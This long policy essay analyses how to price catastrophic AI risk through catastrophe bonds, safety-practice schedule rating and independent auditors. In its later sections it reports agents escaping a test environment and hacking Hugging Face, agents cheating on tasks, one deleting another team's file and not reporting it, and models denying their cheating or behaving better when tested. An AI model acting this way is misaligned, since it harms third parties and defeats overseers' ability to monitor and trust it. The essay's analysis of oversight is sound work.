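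The article bases its estimate of the market's size on what developers might be willing to spend. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they would spend $50 million in total. At 10% to 14% of collateral per year, that would support roughly $350 million to $500 million in collateral. The article calls this a floor and estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

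Even $500 million is only 0.5% of the $100 billion example layer. *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond* (Gallin, 2025) reports that Beazley has a little over $1 billion of cyber excess-of-loss cover, which the company describes as the largest such programme in the market. The entire catastrophe bond market, for every kind of disaster, stood at $42 billion at the end of 2023, according to Pain. If investors did supply $100 billion at these prices, developers would pay $10 billion to $14 billion a year for an expected payout of $2 billion.

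A small bond could still help set a price for the whole layer. The state could sell investors 0.5% of the layer, so that they lose half a cent for every dollar the layer pays out, and use their spread to work out what to charge for the rest. But the spread would be easy to manipulate. Suppose the agency divides it by six to estimate the expected loss. If a fund friendly to the developer bought the whole $500 million issue at a spread of 6% instead of 12%, the fund would give up $30 million a year, while the premium on the layer would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. The agency would have to keep developers and their allies out of the sale, which would be as hard as keeping them out of a prediction market.

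Under the AI Frontiers proposal, every developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would compile the index from evaluations and audits of each developer's safety practices, much as credit agencies rate borrowers, and better practices would lower the surcharge. Developers would also have to publish enough information for investors to form their own views.

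At the proposed scale, the incentive would be tiny. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better score cut its payment from 14% to 10%, and the article says that the leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. The index also gives the assessors, rather than the investors, much of the power to decide which developer pays more. (How they might score safety practices is a separate question.)

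A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", deals with harms that today's systems already cause, such as a chatbot falsely accusing a real person of a crime. Each developer would write its own trigger, auditors would rate its risk management, and the collateral would go to the victims. Investors would demand a higher yield if the trigger was vague or the rating was poor. The bonds could therefore cover new kinds of failure that no regulator had listed. But a low yield could mean either that a system is safe or that its trigger is so narrow that the bond will almost never pay out, so an agency comparing developers would need the same trigger for all of them. Small harms happen often enough for investors to learn from their mistakes, but a good record on defamation claims would be weak evidence about a $10 billion disaster.

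### Why a spread is not a probability

A catastrophe bond's spread covers the expected loss and pays investors for bearing the risk. The payment for risk depends heavily on whether the loss would come at the same time as losses on their other investments. A hurricane rarely affects a pension fund's other investments much, so a hurricane bond helps the fund diversify. But an AI disaster could reduce the value of a fund's catastrophe bonds and its technology shares on the same day.

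Suppose a disaster would cut an investor's wealth by 30%. In one standard model of caution, each remaining dollar would then be worth about 2.9 times as much to the investor. A bond with an expected loss of 2% would need a spread of nearly 6% to compensate, even if everyone agreed on the probability. (Disagreement about the probability could add an ambiguity loading.)

This kind of crash is plausible because AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that they account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Cyber bonds offer some reassurance, since Pain cites research that found major cyber incidents have had little lasting effect on share prices. But none of those incidents was on the scale at issue here. AI Frontiers notes that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology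 shares. They would probably want the spread to cover the cost of that protection.

To estimate expected loss from a bond's spread, an agency must divide the spread by a multiple that it cannot observe. If an AI bond paid a spread of 12%, the expected loss would be 6% at a multiple of 2 but only 2% at a multiple of 6. On the example layer, the pure premium would be $6 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second. Existing bonds don't settle which multiple to use. The table applies some of their multiples to the same 12% spread, using figures from Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* and Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, which reports an analysis by the rating agency AM Best.

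| Bond | Multiple | Implied expected loss | Pure premium on the example layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism bond, 2026 | 2.18 | 5.5% | $5.5 billion |
| Average property bond, 2025 | 2.97 | 4.0% | $4.0 billion |
| PoleStar Re 2026-1, Class C | 5.1 | 2.3% | $2.3 billion |
| PoleStar Re 2026-1, Class A | 8.5 | 1.4% | $1.4 billion |
| Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds, highest | 11.3 | 1.1% | $1.1 billion |

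The terrorism bond's multiple is lower than the average for property, even though terrorism is about as hard to model as cyberattacks. A hard-to-model risk therefore doesn't always have a high multiple.

A fivefold range is narrow compared with the 300-fold range of the five estimates for the example layer, but bond spreads would barely distinguish the lowest of those estimates. A straight line through the three classes of PoleStar Re notes gives a spread of about 5% plus 2.8 times the expected loss. On that line, expected losses of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.3% would mean spreads of 5.0%, 5.2% and 5.8%. The premium for the third should be 30 times the premium for the first, but their spreads differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the usual room for negotiation over a new bond. Beazley's Class A notes, for example, came to market with a guide range of 7 to 8%. The line is rough because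 it rests on three points, and it may bend as expected loss approaches zero. Even so, investors have little reason to lock up their money for three years for almost no return, however safe the bond.

### Do investors know more than the modelling firms?

A modelling firm normally estimates a catastrophe bond's expected loss before investors see the bond. If investors set the spread by multiplying that estimate by the year's market multiple, an agency that divides the spread by the same multiple will get the firm's estimate back and mistake it for an independent one.

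Alexander Braun studied several hundred catastrophe bond issues from 1997 to 2012 and found that modelled expected loss was the most important influence on the spread. The region covered, the sponsor, the state of the reinsurance market and the yields on similarly rated corporate bonds also affected it. Most of these factors would give an agency no new information about the disaster itself.

Investors sometimes doubt the models. The first cyber bonds paid more than eight times the modelled loss on average, while Pain gives a multiple of about 4 for bonds covering unusual risks such as meteorites and volcanoes. Buyers of Beazley's first widely tradable cyber bond could study results from two modelling firms, which is rare for property bonds. But a high multiple could mean that investors thought the models' estimates were too low, disliked the uncertainty, or wanted extra pay for learning about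 an unfamiliar product.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Some investors reportedly hadn't known that an accident, and not only an attack, could trigger their catastrophe bonds. Investors who had carefully researched the probability of a payout would probably have known this.

The multiple is also unreliable because it changes over time. AM Best found that the multiples on Beazley's bonds fell from between 10.5 and 11.3 in 2024 to between 5.1 and 8.5 in the latest issue. AM Best suggested that the extra pay for novelty was shrinking, or that sponsors had become better at explaining their business. Artemis reports that reinsurance for cyber risks had become plentiful. An agency that kept dividing by 11 while the true multiple fell to 7 would have concluded that the risk had dropped by more than a third, even if the modelled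 loss had not changed.

The models also change over time. Pain describes a round of updates in which two of the three main cyber modelling firms raised their estimates for ransomware and cloud failures. The third removed some of its most severe events, and its estimate of extreme losses fell sharply. A bond's expected loss can therefore depend on which firm the sponsor hires and when.

No established industry models AI disasters, so the estimate of a bond's expected loss would probably come from an expert panel or an agency. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that bonds can't replace underwriting and audits, because outsiders know much less than the developers. Investors might still catch a careless assumption, since they would lose money by accepting it. But they would be checking an existing estimate, so an agency that averaged their figure with the panel's would count much of the same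 evidence twice.

### If nobody buys the bond

AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be informative, because bonds that do not sell at plausible prices would signal that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. There is some logic to this. The model behind AI risk bonds compares a safe investment that turns $1 into r dollars with a bond that turns $1 into R dollars, or into nothing if the trigger occurs. If P is the probability of the trigger and a measures the investor's caution, the two are equally attractive when

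1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − P)(1 − e^(−aR)).

Once P reaches e^(−ar), no yield is high enough to attract a buyer. With a safe return of 4%, that limit is 4.4% for an investor whose caution is 3, and 1.6% for one whose caution is 4. The first investor would buy a bond with a 2% risk if it paid about 23%, while the second would refuse it at any price. So a failed sale can come from greater caution as easily as from greater danger. (The model exaggerates the effect, because the investor puts everything into one bond.)

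Real investors have many other reasons to refuse. Pain notes that some funds have no authority to buy cyber risk and that changing their mandates can take a long time. In 2020, only 5% of the investors behind these funds liked the idea of cyber bonds. In Willard (2026), *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*, the fund manager Luca Albertini says that investing in risks such as AI requires suitable funds.

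The supply of bonds is also a poor measure of danger. No new widely tradable cyber bonds had appeared in 2026 by early September, although a modelling firm's executive quoted in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) saw no shortage of interest from investors. The rating agency S&P attributed the lack of new bonds to plentiful ordinary reinsurance, according to Willard (2026) in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*. Beazley returned to the market in November, seeking at least $200 million, according to Evans (2026) in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*.

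These other explanations make a failed sale weak evidence of high risk. Suppose an agency thinks high and low risk are equally likely, and expects a new AI bond to fail to sell 90% of the time if the risk is high and 70% of the time if it is low. A failed sale would raise the agency's estimate of the chance of high risk from 50% to only 56%. If low-risk bonds failed to sell just 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to 90%, but no one could assume that failure rate until AI bonds had sold successfully for years.

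The agency would learn more by asking investors to bid the lowest spread they would accept on each of several developers' bonds, all with the same size, term and trigger wording. Investors' mandates, market conditions and fear of falling technology shares would affect all the bids in much the same way. If investors wanted 12% from one developer and 20% from another, the agency would have a good reason to inspect the second.

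## Scoring safety practices to adjust each developer's premium

Insurers of factories and shops rarely estimate each customer's risk from scratch. They start from a standard price for that type of business, inspect the premises, and raise or lower the price according to what they find. This practice is called schedule rating. A state could take its standard price from an expert panel or an actuarial agency, then use inspections to decide which developers pay more and which pay less. (The safety index proposed for catastrophe bonds would need a similar scoring system.)

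### Credits, debits and caps

The insurer multiplies a base rate by the customer's exposure, then applies percentage credits for features that lower risk and debits for those that raise it. Suppose a bakery has a payroll of $1 million and the base rate for workplace injuries is $2 per $100 of payroll, so the standard premium is $20,000. If an inspector gives a 10% credit for safety training and a 4% debit for an unguarded dough mixer, the bakery pays $18,800.

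Many American states limit these adjustments. Ohio Administrative Code's *Risk modification plans* caps them at 25% in either direction, as do Washington Administrative Code's *Schedule rating plan rules* and New Jersey Administrative Code's *Standards for commercial insurance rating plans*. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rating plan rules and standards* sets the limit at 15%, or usually 25% when the insurer also adjusts for past claims. Some workers' compensation insurers in Texas have a limit of 40%, according to filings listed by the Texas Department of Insurance.

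Without a cap, an insurer could call any discount a safety credit. The Michigan Office of Financial and Insurance Services found insurers doing roughly that in *Schedule Rating Plans in Property and Casualty Programs* (2000). Some had given credits and debits without documentation, and a few plans allowed adjustments of 40% or 50%. The office told insurers to justify every score in writing, and to supply credible loss statistics if they wanted a range wider than 25%. Nobody could supply such statistics for AI catastrophes. But these rules bind private insurers, so Congress could choose a wider range for a federal indemnity.

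Ohio also forbids insurers from adjusting for anything that the base rate already reflects. An AI agency could easily make this mistake by giving a developer credit for excellent security that the expert panel had already considered when it estimated a yearly risk of 0.88%. The agency should therefore ask the panel to estimate the risk for a developer with average practices, and have inspectors assess how each developer differs from that average.

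### Grading fire departments and reactors

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) grades how well American towns can fight fires, and most property insurers use its grades. ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* lists up to 50 points for the fire department, 40 for the water supply, 10 for handling emergency calls and 5.5 for fire prevention. Staffing is worth 15 points, and testing hydrants is worth 7. ISO deducts points if the fire department is much better than the water supply or the reverse, because good fire engines are of little use without water. Towns with 90 points or more are in class 1 and those with fewer than 10 are in class 10, according to the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal. For some classes, towns must also meet minimum criteria, however many points they have.

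ISO grades a town's ability to fight fires. ISO's *Can One Fire Affect Our Community’s PPC?* explains that one serious fire does not normally change the grade, unless a review of the fire reveals wider deficiencies. An AI schedule would also have to grade safety practices rather than past losses, since no developer has a record of catastrophes.

American nuclear insurers have only slightly more evidence to work from. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write that underwriters still rely mainly on judgment after more than 60 years because the industry has had so few losses. Underwriters consider each reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history, and size and location usually matter most. To assess operating history, they compare the reactor's radioactive releases, abnormal events and regulatory record with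 those of all other insured reactors, then apply a credit or charge to its premium. Unlike the government's old indemnity fee, this gives operators some reward for running a plant well. Trout and colleagues report that engineering inspections have changed nuclear premiums by up to about 40%.

In 2019 a nuclear site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of cover. The insurers put about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and return whatever is left after ten years. In 2018 they returned about 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. The refund corrects for overcharging when nobody knows the right price, but it depends on claims across the whole industry, so one careful operator can do little to increase it.

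### Whether better scores mean lower losses

Fire grades have been better at identifying very poor protection than at ranking good fire departments. ISO's *How prepared is your local fire department?* puts losses per $1,000 of insured property at least twice as high in the worst-graded towns as in the best. ISO's parent company sells the grades, so an outside test is more useful. *Fire Protection Classifications for Homeowners Insurance*, by VonSeggern, Feldmeier and colleagues, compared the grades with homeowners' claims in Michigan. The study adjusted premiums to a common level so that a higher ratio of losses to premiums meant worse fire losses.

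| ISO class | Fire losses as a share of adjusted premium |
|---|---|
| 3 | 38.0% |
| 4 | 24.4% |
| 5 | 21.3% |
| 6 | 27.9% |
| 7 | 31.5% |
| 8 | 41.8% |
| 9 | 57.7% |
| 10 | 65.4% |

From class 5 to class 10, losses rise steadily and roughly triple. Among the better-protected towns in classes 3 to 6, losses do not rise consistently with class, and class 3 has the highest losses of the four. Frontier developers probably resemble those better-protected towns, because they all have security teams, safety tests and written policies. A schedule would therefore have to rank them within the range where the fire grades tracked losses least well.

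VonSeggern and colleagues suggested adjusting the grades of larger towns using their own fire claims. The record of a town with n claims would get a weight of √(n/683), and the state average would get the rest. Seven claims would give a weight of about 10%. The record of a developer with no catastrophes would get a weight of zero, so this method can't correct a bad AI schedule.

There have been too few nuclear claims for a comparable test of nuclear ratings, but cyber insurance has many more. Trout and colleagues report that the most successful quarter of large cyber insurers paid out 29% less of their premiums in claims than the market average. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. The researchers credit careful customer selection and required security controls. However, they sorted the insurers by their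 results, so some gap would appear even if insurers differed only in luck. In Germany, cyber losses rose by around 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. That is encouraging, although careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance.

### Compute, revenue or usage

A schedule adjusts a premium that already depends on the exposure base, and the choice of base can matter more than the adjustments. Suppose five developers must together pay $4.41 billion, an average of $882 million each. One of them uses 30% of the industry's training compute but handles 10% of the industry's customer requests. It would pay $1.32 billion if the state divided the bill by compute and $441 million if the state divided it by usage.

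Compute is hard to hide because it requires chips and electricity, but it stays the same however many people use the model. Revenue is easy to audit but misses models that a developer gives away or uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity test escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). No customer was paying for those agents, so a charge based on revenue would have missed that risk.

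Trout and colleagues prefer to measure usage directly, such as by the number of requests or the amount of text processed. They compare this to the devices that car insurers use to record how people drive. Usage is a good measure of everyday risk, but it would give a million homework questions far more weight than one conversation about making a pathogen. Combining compute and usage would cover more of the danger, since compute would represent accidents during training and testing, and usage would represent misuse by customers. If the state gave compute a 40% weight and usage 60%, the developer in the example would pay $794 million.

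*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a formula for dividing the costs of a disaster that the developer responsible can't pay. The other developers would cover those costs in proportion to their riskiness, which the state could approximate from each developer's compute, number of model parameters and AI revenue. If a disaster left $30 billion unpaid, a developer with a 20% share would owe $6 billion, even though it had done nothing wrong.

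Friedman argues that this would give developers a reason to monitor one another and to reduce their own risk. The monitoring is plausible, since rivals understand the technology better than most inspectors do. But the formula gives developers less reason to reduce their own risk because, like Trout's compute-based fee, it ignores safety practices. A developer could also train a smaller model for longer, which would reduce the number of parameters without making the model less capable. Friedman models the formula on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. But the corporation's charges also depend on examiners' ratings of how well each bank manages its risks, and a safety schedule would supply similar ratings for AI developers.

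### A schedule for frontier developers

Trout and colleagues suggest a single score for AI agents, modelled on the fire grades. It would cover how current the safeguards are, how well the monitoring works, how the system performs under stress and how well the organization manages risk. They write mainly about businesses that use agents. A schedule for a company that trains frontier models might look like this, with invented percentages that add up to the usual cap.

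| Feature | What an inspector could test | Largest credit or debit |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Whether hired attackers can copy them | 7% |
| Containment during testing | Whether an agent can reach outside systems | 6% |
| Monitoring of agents | How much planted misbehaviour staff detect | 6% |
| Incident response | How quickly staff can shut down a model in a drill | 3% |
| Governance | Whether safety staff can stop a launch, and ever have | 3% |

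Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Each percentage point on a base of $882 million equals $8.8 million a year.

Adding up the points can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a developer earns every credit except the one for containment, where it gets the full debit because its agents can escape during tests. Its total is still a 13% credit, so it pays $767 million, which is $115 million less than the standard premium. The agency could copy the deduction ISO applies to a town with good fire engines but no water supply. It could also refuse all credits until a developer meets a minimum standard for every feature.

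Test results could also replace some of the missing loss data. Trout and colleagues call evaluation scores "quasi-actuarial" and use them in this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Ordinary performance tests estimate how often a system fails. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, shows how bad a failure could be. The accumulation loading covers the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles a million refund requests a year, and in 10,000 simulated requests it wrongly pays 20, at an average cost of $150 each. The shop should expect 2,000 such mistakes a year, costing $300,000. Unlike past claims, the simulation reflects the system the shop uses now.

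Testing works much less well for catastrophes. If an agent makes no attempt to escape in 10,000 test runs, testers can be 95% confident that it would try less than about once in 3,300 runs. A developer that ran a billion tasks a year could still face as many as 300,000 attempts. To rule out a rate above one in a billion, testers would need about three billion runs without an attempt. They would still have to estimate how many attempts would succeed and how many of those would cause a disaster.

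Trout and colleagues propose repeating the technical tests about once a quarter and auditing all the safety controls once a year. Customers would have time to fix any defects before a second round, and those that failed to fix them would pay more or lose their cover. Frontier developers can release a more capable model between two quarterly tests, so an AI agency should also test each major model before its release.

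### A tenfold difference under a 25% cap

With an $882 million base premium and adjustments capped at 25% either way, the best developer pays $662 million and the worst pays $1.10 billion. If the two are the same size, their average yearly risk is 0.882%, and the worst is ten times as likely to cause a disaster, then their true yearly probabilities are about 0.16% for the best and 1.60% for the worst.

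| | Safer developer | Riskier developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pure premium | $160 million | $1,604 million | $1,443 million |
| Premium with a 25% cap | $662 million | $1,103 million | $441 million |
| Premium with a 40% cap | $529 million | $1,235 million | $706 million |

The 25% cap removes more than two-thirds of the difference between the two developers' accurate premiums. The safer developer pays about $500 million too much and the riskier one about $500 million too little. If prices were accurate, the riskier developer could save $1.44 billion a year by becoming as safe as its rival, but under the schedule it would save only $441 million. The schedule would have to allow adjustments of up to about 82% in either direction to charge accurate prices.

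A wide range of premium adjustments makes sense only if inspectors can tell which of the two developers is safer. If they are right 65% of the time, the developer they rate safer has an expected cost of about $666 million, almost exactly its premium under the 25% cap. If they were right 90% of the time, the fair premiums would be $305 million for the developer rated safer and $1.46 billion for the other. A 25% cap is therefore reasonable for a schedule that is only a little more accurate than chance. Given the Michigan fire data, there is little reason to expect much more from a new AI schedule, but the state could widen the range if the scores later proved good at predicting serious incidents.

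### Small failures and catastrophes

A score that predicted ordinary incidents well might still not predict catastrophes. Schedule rating for AI relies on the assumption that practices that prevent small losses also prevent very large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a statement based on the same assumption about AI models themselves.

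There is some evidence that cheating by AI models can lead to more serious harm. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The Hugging Face break-in also began with agents trying to cheat on a test. Because the agents were poorly contained, they attacked another company instead of only producing an invalid test score.

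The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers, is a warning against relying too much on safety scores. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. Handrails and protective gloves prevent common injuries, but they don't keep a tower from being overfilled with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City.

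The size of a premium credit should depend on how much small incidents and catastrophes share the same causes. Suppose a developer's new monitoring system prevents 80% of its small incidents, but only a third of its catastrophe risk comes from the same kinds of failure. The system would reduce catastrophe risk by about 27%, so an 80% credit would be far too generous. Monitoring and containment probably matter for both kinds of loss. Training a chatbot to invent fewer refund policies would reduce everyday claims but wouldn't make the model's weights harder to steal. The agency should give credit for a practice only if it can describe how that practice would interrupt one of its catastrophe scenarios.

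### Gray Swan's tracker

Measured behaviour varies far more between models than a 25% cap would allow premiums to vary. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. It includes a test of "reward hacking", which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is a model's average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting what it had done.

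| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is 78 times the lowest. But one Google model's rate is almost eight times the other's, so the agency would have to decide which model represents Google. Using the better one would reward Google for a product that some of its customers don't use. The agency should also treat small gaps with caution, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points to its average, more than the difference between Astra and Fable.

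The cheating score covers only a small part of the schedule. It does not measure whether thieves could copy a model's weights, whether staff would notice an escape, or what an unreleased model might do. It also measures how often agents cheat, not how much damage they cause, so a strong model that rarely cheats could be more dangerous than a weak one that often does. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

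The AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An inspector therefore can't rely on a model's account of its own behaviour. The institute used another AI model to search the records for rule-breaking, and treats its results as minimum rates because that monitor can miss some cheating. If developers used different monitors, the developer with the weakest one could appear to have the safest model.

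### What happens when the score is worth money

For years, cyber insurers relied on annual security questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty. One customer told the insurer Travelers that it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity. After a ransomware attack, Travelers discovered that the customer had used it only for its firewall, and in 2022 it sued to cancel the policy. Insurers now also scan customers' systems from outside. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recommends that AI insurers start with such adaptive methods, and asks whether outside verification will otherwise turn into box-ticking.

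An outside scan would reveal little about a frontier developer, because most of the features in the schedule are internal. Inspectors would have to enter the company, and they could still end up ticking boxes. A developer can write an excellent plan for shutting down a dangerous model without ever rehearsing it. A surprise drill is a better test because it costs more to fake. Inspectors could also plant a harmless imitation of an escaped agent and record how long the staff take to notice it. (Who appoints the inspectors also affects how hard they look.)

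Models may behave better when they detect a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests, while on the road some produced up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. If a model cheats on 5% of ordinary tasks, but detects 80% of tests and never cheats on those, its measured cheating rate would be 1%. Inspectors could check for this by comparing test results with records of the model's real work, though they would need the developer's permission or a legal power to see those records.

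Developers would also have a reason to improve the score without improving safety. If a 6% credit is worth $53 million a year, a developer could profit by spending $10 million to train a model on scenarios that resemble the test, even if the model still cheats elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which helps, but a developer can still learn from the published descriptions what kinds of scenario to expect. The agency could change the scenarios every quarter and keep some types of test entirely secret, although secrecy would make it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair debit.

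If all five developers learned to earn the full 25% credit, the state would collect $3.31 billion instead of $4.41 billion, even if the total risk had not changed. The agency could prevent the shortfall by grading developers against one another so that credits and debits always balanced, but then a real improvement by the whole industry would earn nobody a discount. A better approach is to keep the standards fixed between yearly reviews and lower the base rate only if the panel reduces its own risk estimate after seeing how the scores have changed.

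## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even with a 25% cap, the gap between the best and worst safety scores is worth $441 million a year. The firm that awards the score might earn $20 million for its work. If the developer chooses that firm and can replace it next year, a strict auditor risks losing the contract. This can distort the scores even without bribery, because developers can keep dropping strict auditors until they find a lenient one.

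### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its most polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their smoke and waste water and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

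About half the plants, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper testing. Engineers then visited some of the plants unannounced and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

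Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

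The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Safety scores are also harder to check than smoke readings. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, and an AI agency could repeat a test of whether an agent can escape its test environment. But two honest inspectors might disagree about whether safety staff really have the power to stop a launch.

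Back-checks matter more when the harm is rare, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a strict score raises the chance of losing a client by 40 percentage points, and the client is worth $25 million in future profit. Strictness then costs the auditor $10 million on average. Suppose also that an auditor caught being lenient loses a licence worth $100 million. If only a catastrophe can expose leniency, and one happens in 1% of years, leniency costs an average of $1 million a year. If the agency repeats the tests behind a fifth of all scores and always catches a lenient one, leniency costs an average of $20 million. Strictness becomes more profitable than leniency once the agency checks more than a tenth of scores.

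### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, are the usual warning about auditors paid by the companies they judge. They once sold ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In the years between, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared 797 corporate bonds and found that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

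Competition may make this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less well.

Other research suggests that payment explains less than critics assume. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003), at the Federal Reserve, looked for signs that rating agencies delayed downgrades to please the issuers who paid them. They concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputation with investors. Samuel Bonsall (2014) studied the same switch to issuer payment and found signs that it made ratings more informative, perhaps because paying clients shared more private information. The agencies overrated mortgage securities before 2008 partly because their models underestimated how many homeowners could default at once, and they might have made the same mistake if investors had paid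 them.

These findings are compatible, because reputation works best where mistakes soon become visible. Companies default on ordinary bonds every year, so investors can tell whether an agency's ratings are accurate. An auditor of catastrophe risk could be lenient for decades without anyone noticing.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several American lawmakers want the government to license private firms, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether developers control their risks adequately. The most ambitious federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its verification rules apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to "retain" a licensed IVO to assess its safety practices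 continuously, including for models it uses only internally.

The bill doesn't assign IVOs to developers or create a public fund to pay them, so a developer would presumably choose a licensed IVO and pay it directly. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs largely to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. The rules must require IVOs to report where their money comes from. To get a licence, a firm must also demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, which could be difficult if its only customers are AI developers.

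The bill is stricter about a separate yearly audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its own published safety plan. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The bill doesn't bar an IVO's fee from depending on the result, though the Under Secretary could add that rule. Even an auditor paid a fixed fee would want to be hired again the next year.

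The reporting rules are better designed. At least every six months, the IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before officials see it. If an IVO discovers that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers may redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but officials can demand the full report and review any redaction that looks too broad.

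An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A power company that lost $5 billion of equipment could not sue the IVO, even for willful misconduct.

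The bill's basic test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two developers could both pass while one was ten times as dangerous as the other, so an agency setting prices would need the underlying test results as well as the verdict.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. A similar bill in California, which would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting a private body's standards, failed. Connecticut has enacted a similar scheme as a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

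### Making the verifier pay for its mistakes

Weil argues that independent verification organisations (IVOs) would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, since developers could shop around for a lenient one. The government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but he points out that it would need the expertise to second-guess their technical judgments. If it had that expertise, it would have much less reason to rely on private verifiers.

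The last step of this argument is too strong. In Gujarat, back-checking a sample of readings took far fewer people than auditing every plant would have. A government that could thoroughly check one safety score in five would still benefit from having private firms produce the other four.

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurer act as verifier. Insurers have a reason to price the risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO. The government would only need to set the minimum coverage and make sure that insurers could pay claims. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to include this.

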